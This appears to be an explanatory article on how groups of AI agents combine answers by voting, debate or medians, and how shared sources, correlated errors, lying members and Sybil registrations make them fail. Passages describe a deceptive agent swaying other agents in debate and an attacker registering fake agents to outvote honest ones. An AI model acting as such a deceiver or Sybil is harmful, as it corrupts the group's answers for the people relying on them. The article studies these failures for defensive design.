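# How groups of AI agents resist misinformation, and when they fail together

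## What does it mean to rely on a group of agents?

An AI agent is an AI model together with its instructions and tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. An agent receives information, gives answers and may exchange messages with other agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how such systems went from working alone on narrow tasks to searching the web, keeping long-term memories, operating other software and handing parts of a job to one another.

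Developers often put the same question to several agents and combine their answers into one. A group of agents or models used this way is an ensemble, and the procedure for combining the answers is the aggregation rule. The simplest rule is a majority vote. A weighted vote counts some members more than others, and numerical answers can be combined by taking their median. Developers hope that members will make different mistakes, so that the correct answers of most members outweigh the errors of a few. They hope ensembles will resist misinformation in the same way. Misinformation here means false or misleading content that reaches an agent, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

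In one hypothetical case, seven agents must decide whether a manufacturer recalled a certain bicycle helmet in 2023. They can't access the public register of recalls, so each agent has only what its model learned in training and whatever documents it happens to have received. Each answers "recalled" or "not recalled", and the answer with at least four votes becomes the group's answer. There was no recall, but none of the agents can know that.

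In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a test run can reject wrong answers, so only one member of the group needs to find the right one. Without such a check, the group has to choose among its answers using only the answers themselves. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of choosing, including majority voting and votes weighted by each model's stated confidence. None consistently beat a single answer from a single model, even with 25 times as much computation.

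An experiment in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) tests an even simpler case. An agent must state the value of an invented business record, such as the dispatch state of a warehouse. The experimenters choose the correct value at random from two options, so the agent can't know it from training. The agent gets three reports from earlier assistants and a warning that the reports may be stale or wrong, but no access to the record. It can only compare the reports with one another, so it has no way to tell if two of the three are wrong.

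### Sampling, voting and debate

The cheapest group is a single model asked the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At any temperature above zero, the same question can produce different reasoning and sometimes a different answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling many responses and keeping the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical gain, in which Google's PaLM-540B model answered 56.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with one attempt and 74.4 per cent with a vote over 40 attempts.

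Sampling works well on arithmetic partly because there are so many ways to be wrong. A model that finds the right number in only 30 per cent of its attempts still gets the vote right if its other attempts scatter over dozens of different numbers. The helmet question has only one wrong answer, so the errors can't scatter. Suppose the model gives that wrong answer, "recalled", in 60 per cent of its samples. A majority of seven independent samples is then wrong about 71 per cent of the time, and adding samples pushes the figure towards 100. The guide's claim that accuracy only rises with more samples cannot hold for a question like this one. More randomness doesn't help much either. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in just 2.9 per cent of the cases they compared.

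A more expensive group consists of different models that vote without seeing one another's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) formalizes this by sorting equivalent answers into classes, taking the largest class, and recording the share of models in it as the level of agreement. If five of seven models answer "not recalled", the agreement is 0.71. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call repeated samples from one model an inner crowd and a pool of different models an outer crowd. Models from different developers should make different mistakes, which is the reason to pay for an outer crowd. That reason is weaker the more their errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same questions.

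In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own before the group decides. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, used a common form of debate in which three agents speak in a fixed order, state final answers after the third turn and vote anonymously, with up to two more turns to break a tie. In a variant without a vote, the group's answer is the last speaker's.

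Debate lets agents share good arguments. If one of the seven remembers that the recall concerned another helmet with a similar name, it can tell the other six, which a silent vote doesn't allow. But after a debate, the seven answers are no longer separate judgements, and a 7–0 result may be one agent's opinion repeated by the other six. Researchers disagree about whether the benefit outweighs this loss. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) lists several studies in which discussion beat voting or solitary reasoning and several in which it made no difference. The paper attributes these mixed results to how accurate the agents are alone and how often they keep a dissenting answer to themselves.

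### How falsehood gets in

When seven agents vote without discussion, the majority is still right if three of them are wrong, whatever caused their errors, as long as the other four are right. The cause still matters because it largely determines how many agents are wrong at the same time.

Even when nobody feeds an agent anything false, the model itself can have a fact wrong, for example because its training text confused two helmet brands. If seven different models vote and only one has this confusion, the correct answer wins 6–1. If the seven are all samples of the confused model, they share the confusion. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes questions of this kind, on which most of a model's lines of reasoning end at the same wrong answer. Different models may also have picked up the same confusion from similar training text, in which case a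 vote helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

If one agent in a group of seven reads a false web page, its answer is quite likely to be wrong. When Becker and colleagues gave single agents a false passage relevant to the question, accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant or empty passages mostly lowered it by 6 points or less. Voting works well in this case because the other six agents never saw the page, so if they leaned toward the right answer before, they still do.

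If all seven agents read the same false page, a vote among them may not correct the error. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested something similar by publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. A vote among those four products would have gone three to one for the false claim, with two of the three wrong votes coming from Google. This was one reporter's test, not a controlled experiment, but Claude's response shows how a vote could in principle still reach the right answer when every agent has read the false page, provided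 most of them distrust the source.

A Swedish team ran a more elaborate experiment by inventing an eye disease, "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), starting in early 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later presented the disease as fact, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

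Discussion does not make up for a shared false source either. When all three agents in Becker and colleagues' debates had read the same false passage, the group finished 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing. (The researchers used only passages that two other models had checked for pointing to the wrong answer, so these figures describe misinformation of the more potent sort.)

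A group can also go wrong because a member lies. If members vote without discussion, a liar controls only one vote. If a group of seven would have voted 5–2 for the right answer and one of the five lies instead, the right answer still wins 4–3. Four liars would outvote the other three. In the technical literature, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things.

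When agents debate before voting, a deceptive member can change other members' votes as well as cast its own. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) compares honest groups with groups that contain one deceiver, excluding the deceiver's vote and the vote from the corresponding seat in the honest groups. The infiltrated groups still did worse at reaching a truthful majority, so the damage must have come from what the deceiver told the others. About 85 per cent of the final gap was already present as soon as the agents could read one another's testimony.

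### Agreement, stability and truth

Agreement is the share of members that give the same answer. Stability under attack means the group's answer stays the same when an adversary interferes up to a stated limit, for instance by changing a given number of members' votes. Truth means the answer matches the facts.

The stability of a majority vote is easy to calculate. If an odd number of members vote on a yes-or-no question and the winning side leads by *m* votes, an attacker has to change (*m* + 1)/2 votes to reverse the result. For example, an attacker would have to change one vote to reverse a 4–3 decision and four to reverse a 7–0 decision.

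Now suppose that all seven agents have read and believed the same mistaken blog post about the helmet. They vote 7–0 for "recalled", which is false, and an attacker who controls three of the agents cannot change the outcome. The same margin also makes the error harder to correct. If three of the agents later find the manufacturer's accurate statement and change their minds, the group still answers "recalled", by four votes to three.

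Research on single models has found the same gap between stability and truth. Some classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories) come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter the output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, points out that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong under those small changes. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) describes the extreme case of a function that gives the same output for every input. Such a function always qualifies for a certificate, and an agent that answered "recalled" about every product would pass the same test.

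Agreement between models misleads in a similar way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Pairs of models scored between 0.755 and 0.781, but the models scored only 0.524 to 0.597 against labels that two human raters had settled on after discussion.

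The human labels can be wrong too. The two raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.588), and the researchers had deliberately picked many hard cases. So the models were not necessarily wrong whenever they disagreed with the humans. Still, someone who saw only that the models agreed with each other would have badly overestimated how well they matched an independent judge. Adding more votes does not close this kind of gap and may hide it. In tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, additional samples raised consensus without raising correctness.

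Anyone can measure a group's agreement by counting votes, and an experimenter can measure its stability by attacking it. Checking whether its answers are true requires an answer key, which researchers have because they choose questions whose answers they already know. The seven agents have no answer key, so a group in actual use can see that it is stable and in agreement even when its answer is wrong.

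### What changes without a centre

If one company runs all seven agents, it knows which models they use, keeps a record of what each one read and wrote, and can appoint a checker whose decisions are final. A decentralised network has none of this. Its agents exchange messages and reach decisions without a central authority they all trust. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes the members of such a network as separately administered, each with its own operator, model, memory and configuration.

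Their study concerns agents that pass a task along a chain rather than vote, but agents that vote face the same limits on what they can see. In their model, a compromised agent knows the names and advertised skills of the other agents, the original task and whatever work has reached it so far. It does not know which agents are connected and cannot read messages between other agents. An honest agent has the same limits. In the helmet case, agent 1 might hear "recalled" from agents 2, 3 and 4 and count three sources, because it cannot see that all three got it from agent 5. Zhu and colleagues describe how this problem builds up in open networks, where one agent's output becomes another's evidence, instruction or stored memory, and a local error can persist after the exchange that produced it.

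An agent also can't be sure who the others are. Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind those accounts, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz, the platform could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. This makes majority votes unreliable when anyone can join. With fixed membership, an attacker would have to change four votes to reverse a unanimous vote of seven. With open membership, the attacker can instead register eight new agents and outvote the seven honest ones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

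The missing judge is harder to replace than the missing records. Centralised systems can route every message through a checkpoint, have a trusted party validate intermediate results, or examine a complete log afterwards. Laws and colleagues note that none of these defences transfers directly to a network where no one has that central role. Shared ledgers such as blockchains can partly replace the judge, since they let parties that don't trust each other keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. Zhu and colleagues, who favour the technology, concede that it cannot determine whether the recorded information is true. For example, a ledger could hold seven properly signed votes from seven verified agents for a recall that never took place.

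## Why can a group resist false information better than one agent?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a group is to reach the right answer by majority vote. His result, the jury theorem, still explains most of what developers hope to gain from an ensemble. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions. There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and both are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The group decides by simple majority. Every member has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and the votes are independent, so whether one member is right doesn't change the odds for any other.

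If *p* is above one half, a majority of three or more is right more often than a single member. Its accuracy rises with every two members that join, and it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse, and accuracy sinks towards zero. For an odd number *n* of members, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

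where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* members are right.

Suppose each of the seven agents judging the helmet recall independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Exactly four are right 22.7 per cent of the time, five 31.8 per cent, six 24.7 per cent and all seven 8.2 per cent, so the majority is right 87.4 per cent of the time. With 21 agents, the majority is right 97.4 per cent of the time.

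Adding two agents to the group of seven raises its accuracy from 87.4 to 90.1 per cent. The new agents can change the result only if the seven split 4–3 and both new agents vote with the losing side. They turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability 4.8 per cent, and a right majority into a wrong one with probability 2.0 per cent. The ratio of corrections to new errors is *p* to 1 − *p*, here seven to three, whatever the size of the group.

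The size of the majority also indicates how likely it is to be right. Each extra vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.7, a 4–3 decision is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent's answer. A 5–2 decision is right 92.7 per cent of the time, and a 7–0 decision 99.7 per cent.

A group can still be less accurate than its best member. Grofman and colleagues describe five voters, two of them right 90 per cent of the time and three right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right a little under 88 per cent of the time. Anyone who knew which two were more accurate would do better to ask one of them, or better still to give those two more weight in the vote.

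### Members that always vote for the falsehood

If one of the seven agents always votes "recalled", either because it is lying or because it believed a false page, the correct answer needs four votes from the other six. At *p* = 0.7 that happens 74.4 per cent of the time. With two such agents, four of the remaining five must be right, and the figure drops to 52.8 per cent. With three, all four remaining agents must be right, which happens only 24 per cent of the time.

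What happens as the group grows depends on the share of false voters:

| Share that always votes for the falsehood | 7 agents | 21 agents | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 97.4% | approaches 100% |
| One in seven | 74.4% | 85.9% | approaches 100% |
| Two in seven | 52.8% | 51.5% | approaches 50% |
| Three in seven | 24.0% | 8.5% | approaches 0% |

In a very large group, the proportion of correct votes is close to its expected value. If a share *f* of members always votes for the falsehood and the rest are right with probability *p*, that value is (1 − *f*)*p*. The majority is right if this exceeds one half, so *f* must stay below 1 − 1/(2*p*). This limit is about 17 per cent at *p* = 0.6, 29 per cent (2/7) at *p* = 0.7, and 44 per cent at *p* = 0.9. If the other members are always right, the limit is 50 per cent.

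Below the limit, a given number of false votes matters less in a larger group. A lone agent that believes the falsehood loses its entire 70 per cent chance of being right. One believer among seven lowers the group's chance by 13 percentage points, and one among 21 lowers it by about two. This effect is dilution, in which the other members' surplus of correct votes outweighs a limited number of false ones.

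Dilution doesn't always make the group more accurate than a single agent. When two of the seven agents vote for the false answer, the group's vote is right 52.8 per cent of the time, while each of the other five alone is right 70 per cent of the time. But someone outside the group usually can't tell which agents have read the false page, and an agent picked at random from the seven is right only 50 per cent of the time, so the vote is still slightly better than a random pick.

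A group can tolerate more misinformed agents if they are sometimes right, as most are. If misinformed members are right with probability *q* and the others with probability *p*, a large group stays accurate when the average competence of all its members exceeds one half. Grofman and colleagues call this result the generalized Condorcet jury theorem. When *q* is less than one half, the misinformed share must be below (*p* − ½)/(*p* − *q*). Becker and colleagues found that a false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by between 12 and 43 points. An agent that starts at 70 per cent and loses 43 points is right 27 per cent of the time, and a large group can tolerate nearly 47 per cent of such members. If the loss is 12 points, misinformed members are still right more often than not, so a large group's majority stays accurate whatever share of its members is misinformed. These calculations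 assume that misinformed agents make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same passage.

In small groups, the members' average competence doesn't reliably predict how often the majority is right. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters, two who are right 72 per cent of the time and one who is always wrong. Their average competence is 48 per cent, but the majority is right 51.8 per cent of the time, because it is right whenever the two better voters are both right.

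A member that always votes for the false answer also makes margins misleading. If two members are right 80 per cent of the time and a third is always wrong, a 2–1 decision is right two times in three, while a unanimous decision is always wrong because it includes the third member's vote. The rule that bigger majorities deserve more confidence holds in general only if every member is right more than half the time.

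### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the agents that get it wrong can split their votes among different wrong answers. Suppose someone asks the seven agents which of ten factories made the helmet. Three name the right factory, and the other four each name a different wrong one. Under plurality voting, the most common answer wins even without a majority, so the right factory wins with 43 per cent of the votes.

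List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that if voters choose independently, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner. Its chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. In one of their examples, with five options, each voter is usually wrong, choosing the correct option with probability 35 per cent, one wrong option with 20 per cent and each of the other three with 15 per cent. The correct option still wins outright 51 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 88 per cent with 51 and 97 per cent with 101.

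A group's accuracy depends more on the correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer than on how often each voter is right. In another of List and Goodin's examples, each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct option and 35 and 25 per cent chances of choosing the two wrong ones. These voters are right more often than those in the five-option case, but a group of 51 picks the correct option only 60.5 per cent of the time because so many of their errors go to the same wrong option.

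Coordinated attackers exploit this by all voting for the same wrong answer. If the four mistaken agents in the factory example agree on one factory, the right one loses 4–3. In a large group, let *r* be the probability that an ordinary member gives the attackers' answer by its own mistake. The correct answer then gets a share (1 − *f*)*p* of the votes, and the attackers' answer gets *f* + (1 − *f*)*r*. The correct answer wins only if *f* is below (*p* − *r*)/(1 + *p* − *r*).

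In List and Goodin's five-option example, attackers who all back the most popular wrong option need just over 13 per cent of the votes to win. If they split their votes evenly among the four wrong options, they need more than 37.5 per cent. With two options and *p* = 0.7, every ordinary mistake helps the attackers, so *r* is 0.3 and the formula gives the same limit of 2/7 as before. If ordinary members are equally accurate but their mistakes are spread over many answers, *r* is close to zero and the limit rises to about 41 per cent. A question with many possible answers therefore still helps an accurate group resist a coordinated attack, but a group that relies mainly on scattered errors loses most of its protection.

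A single false web page can have the same effect without any planning, since every agent that believes it will repeat the same wrong answer.

Voting also cannot recover a correct answer that too few members give. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 fairly small language models in groups of up to 30 agents. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 copies of the same model was right on 54.4 per cent of the problems. But a plurality vote of five copies was right on only 34.1 per cent. As more copies vote, the result converges on the answer the model gives most often to that problem, whether or not it is correct.

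The experimenters' set-up probably made voting look weaker than it can be. They asked for an answer before any explanation and used a fairly low temperature, which reduces variation between samples. Google's PaLM-540B had gained about 18 points from voting when it reasoned before answering.

### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, a group can limit the effect of a few false estimates by taking the median, the middle value once the estimates are in order, instead of the more obvious mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and seven agents report 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 500 and 500, the last two having read the same false figure. The mean is about 214, while the median is 101. If the two misinformed agents had reported five million each, the mean would have been over 1.4 million and the median would still have been 101.

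The English scientist Francis Galton argued for the median on democratic grounds. Every other estimate, he wrote in a letter to *Nature* (Galton, 1907), "is condemned in advance by a majority of the voters". In the example, four of the seven agents would say that 100 is too low, and five would say that 150 is too high. An average, Galton complained, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his biography). He tried the median on guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8 per cent.

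Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, an idea that Davies and Gather (2005) trace to work by Hampel in 1968. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as the largest share of the data that one can replace with any values while the result moves only a limited distance. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single report can move it any distance if the report is extreme enough. The median of an odd number *n* of estimates has a breakdown point of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is 3/7 for seven agents and approaches one half in large groups. Loh adds that no rule has a higher breakdown point than the median, among rules whose result rises by *x* whenever every estimate rises by *x*.

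The median can be inaccurate even if false reports move it only a limited distance. If the five other agents had reported 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, two reports of 500 would have shifted the median from 100 to 120. As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest of the others, but false reports can push it towards either end of that range. The median therefore protects the group best when the other agents agree closely and are near the truth. Loh similarly calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it doesn't account for how the estimates are distributed.

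A majority vote is itself a median. If 1 stands for "recalled" and 0 for "not recalled", the middle of seven votes is always the majority's answer. The median's breakdown point of 3/7 is higher than the 2/7 that a large group of voters tolerates at *p* = 0.7 because ordinary voters also make mistakes, which shrink the majority for the correct answer. If the other voters never erred, a large group could tolerate any share under one half, as the median does.

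When nobody is misinformed, the median is less precise than the mean. The biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* notes that the median has a larger probable error on carefully recorded observations. If errors follow a bell curve, a large group using the median needs about 57 per cent more members to match the precision of the mean. A designer who expects false reports will often find the median worth using despite this.

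### Disagreement and the error of the average

Averaging does have a guarantee of its own, which holds for any set of estimates. Let *t* be the truth, *x* an agent's estimate and *m* the mean of all the estimates. Then

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)².

The left side is the squared error of the group's average. The right side is the average squared error of the individual agents minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how far the estimates spread around their mean. The identity follows from writing each error *x* − *t* as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), squaring it and averaging over the agents. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

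Suppose three agents estimate 90, 100 and 116 when the true value is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, which average 118.67. Their mean estimate is 102, and their squared distances from it are 144, 4 and 196, which average 114.67. The difference between the two averages is 4, which is the squared error of the mean estimate.

Because a variance is never negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The group can still do worse than its best member, as it did here, where the agent that answered 100 was exactly right. If all three agents had answered 116, the variance would have been zero and averaging would not have reduced the error.

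Disagreement helps only when the agents' errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. If the third agent reports 400 instead of 116, the variance rises from about 115 to about 20,700, but the average individual squared error rises even more, to about 30,000. The group's estimate moves from 102 to nearly 197.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much error averaging removes when the agents are copies of one model. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and scored errors in powers of ten. About 87 per cent of the squared error was bias that every copy of a model shared on a given question. Averaging five copies reduced the typical error by only about 6 per cent, and 30 copies did little better. A team of five different models of similar size was more accurate than any of its members on the same task.

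### What the arguments assume

Members must be competent on the question at hand, and if they are only barely competent, the group can withstand very little misinformation. A large group whose members are right 55 per cent of the time can tolerate only 9 per cent false voters. On open questions, members can be wrong most of the time, as long as they choose the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

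The theorem's conclusion that very large groups are nearly certain to be right also depends on independent errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that shared evidence can correlate votes even if the voters never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they consider the claim that very large ones become infallible wrong in almost all real applications. They also report a limit on copying that matches the one for false voters. If each member copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability, that probability must stay below 1 − 1/(2*p*) for a growing group to approach certainty, because every copier votes for the falsehood whenever the leader does. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extend the theorem to groups that have such a leader and members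 of unequal competence.

Finally, the number of false votes must stay within the limit, and a voting rule does not ensure this. If fifteen independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 95 per cent of the time. If an attacker registers six more identities that all vote for the falsehood, the majority is right only 51.5 per cent of the time, even though the original fifteen vote as before.

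## What do shared errors do to the benefit of numbers?

Condorcet's assumption of independent votes fails when agents have learned from much the same sources. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 when agents err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Two agents that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time are both wrong on 9 per cent of questions if *r* is 0, on 19.5 per cent if *r* is 0.5, and on 30 per cent if *r* is 1.

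### The effective number of agents

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the *n* scores is the share of the group that is right, and its variance measures how much that share swings from one question to the next. Let σ² be the variance of a single vote, which is *p*(1 − *p*), and let every pair of agents have the same correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the scores is then made up of *n* single variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

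Var = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r) = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding agents shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* towards zero but leaves *r* untouched. An average of *m* independent votes would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of agents, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Fortuna and Bertalanič take this formula from Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For 15 agents with a correlation of 0.5, it gives an effective number of 15/8, or about 1.9. For a thousand such agents, it gives 1.998. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many agents join.

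| Correlation | 7 agents | 15 agents | 101 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | 101 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula also applies to numerical estimates. Suppose 15 agents estimate a quantity, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 units around the truth. The standard deviation of their average is 2.6 units if their errors are independent and 7.3 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more agents cannot bring it below 7.1.

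### One falsehood shared by every agent

The simplest source of correlation is a common cause. Suppose each of the seven agents is still right 70 per cent of the time, but on one question in five they all believe the same falsehood and answer wrongly. On the other questions they err independently and are each right 87.5 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7).

When there is no shared falsehood, the majority of seven is right 99.4 per cent of the time. Overall, it is right 0.8 × 0.994, or 79.5 per cent of the time. Seven independent agents of the same accuracy would be right 87.4 per cent of the time, and 21 of them 97.4 per cent. Where the falsehood is sometimes shared, 21 agents are right just under 80 per cent of the time overall, and adding more cannot raise that above 80.

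Reducing shared falsehoods would help more than reducing the agents' other errors. If the agents never erred on the four questions in five without a shared falsehood, the accuracy of a seven-agent majority vote would rise by only half a percentage point. If shared falsehoods came up on one question in ten instead of one in five, it would rise by about ten points.

In the common-cause group, the shared falsehood also makes a unanimous vote less reliable than a narrow one. The agents are unanimously right 31.4 per cent of the time and unanimously wrong 20 per cent of the time, so a 7–0 decision is right only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent among independent agents. A 4–3 decision is right 87.5 per cent of the time, because the agents never disagree when the shared falsehood is present. Real groups won't follow this pattern so neatly, since some agents will usually resist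 a falsehood that fools the rest. But an observer who suspects a common source still has reason to trust unanimity less.

### Hard questions correlate errors too

Agents can make correlated errors even if they share no source and never communicate, because the same questions can be hard for all of them. Suppose half of all recall questions concern famous brands and half concern obscure ones. Each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of the famous-brand questions and 50 per cent of the obscure-brand questions, and the agents err independently within each half. Two agents are then both wrong on 1 per cent of the famous-brand questions and 25 per cent of the obscure-brand questions, or 13 per cent overall. Each agent is wrong on 30 per cent of all questions, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on only 9 per cent.

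Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for computer programs. Engineers had proposed giving the same specification to several programmers, running all their programs at once and taking a majority vote on the output, a method called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee imagined picking programmers at random from a large population. For each input *x* they defined θ(*x*) as the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. If two programs come from separate random picks, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, that is

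average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independent failure would give only the first term. The programs therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult (apart from inputs that practically never occur). In the recall example the variance is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.3 × 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.19. Fortuna and Bertalanič use the same relation for repeated samples from one language model and credit it to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

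The more the difficulty varies, the more often the programs fail together. However, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* warns that the model's quantities are hard to estimate, and presents the model more as a way to understand why independence fails than to predict how much reliability a particular system loses.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every programmer finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed programs to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that two programs, one of each kind, both fail on the same input is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns. This covariance can be smaller than the variance in the earlier model, and can even be negative. Suppose a second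 kind of agent has the reverse error rates, finding the obscure brands easy and the famous ones hard. One agent of each kind would both be wrong on 5 per cent of questions, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent.

Agents are unlikely to be such neat opposites in practice. Still, the result is a reason to combine agents that find different questions hard, which requires more than having them work separately.

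### The same correlation with different results

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Their formula applies the majority-vote calculation separately to each level of difficulty, then averages the results. Under this formula, two groups can have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation but very different majority-vote accuracy.

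In the first group, the common-cause group from before, each agent is right 70 per cent of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.58. In the second group, all the agents are right on 57.6 per cent of questions. On the remaining 42.4 per cent, each is right only 29.2 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| | Shared falsehood | Many hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each agent | 70% | 70% |
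| Correlation between any two agents | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of seven agents | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority of seven is right | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Majority of a very large group is right | 80% | 57.6% |

Voting adds about ten points in the first group and subtracts more than seven in the second. The difference comes from how the wrong votes are spread across questions. Four wrong votes out of seven are enough to lose a question. In the first group, most of the errors fall on a few questions that get seven wrong votes each, and three of those seven don't change the result. In the second group, a hard question gets about five wrong votes on average, so the same total number of errors loses many more questions.

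Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, on questions with two options, the accuracy of a very large group's majority differs from that of a single agent by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is the single agent's accuracy and *r* is the correlation between agents' errors. At *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.58 the limit is about 17.5 points, so groups with the same *p* and *r* could have majorities that are right anywhere from about 52.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time. Voting therefore changes accuracy little when the correlation is high, but a moderate correlation doesn't determine whether voting helps or hurts.

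Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether a group might have a best size, and it can. Suppose each agent is right 80 per cent of the time on six questions in ten and 45 per cent of the time on the other four. One agent is then right 66 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of nine or eleven agents is right about 74 per cent of the time. Larger groups are less accurate, because extra votes add almost nothing on the easier questions and keep lowering accuracy on the harder ones. Accuracy is back to about 66 per cent with 101 agents and falls towards 60 per cent as the group grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič credit Chen and colleagues (2024) with using such a mixture of questions to explain why voting among language models sometimes gets worse with more calls.

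### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. They debugged their programs with 15 sample data sets and their own tests. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

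Knight and Leveson ran every student's program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

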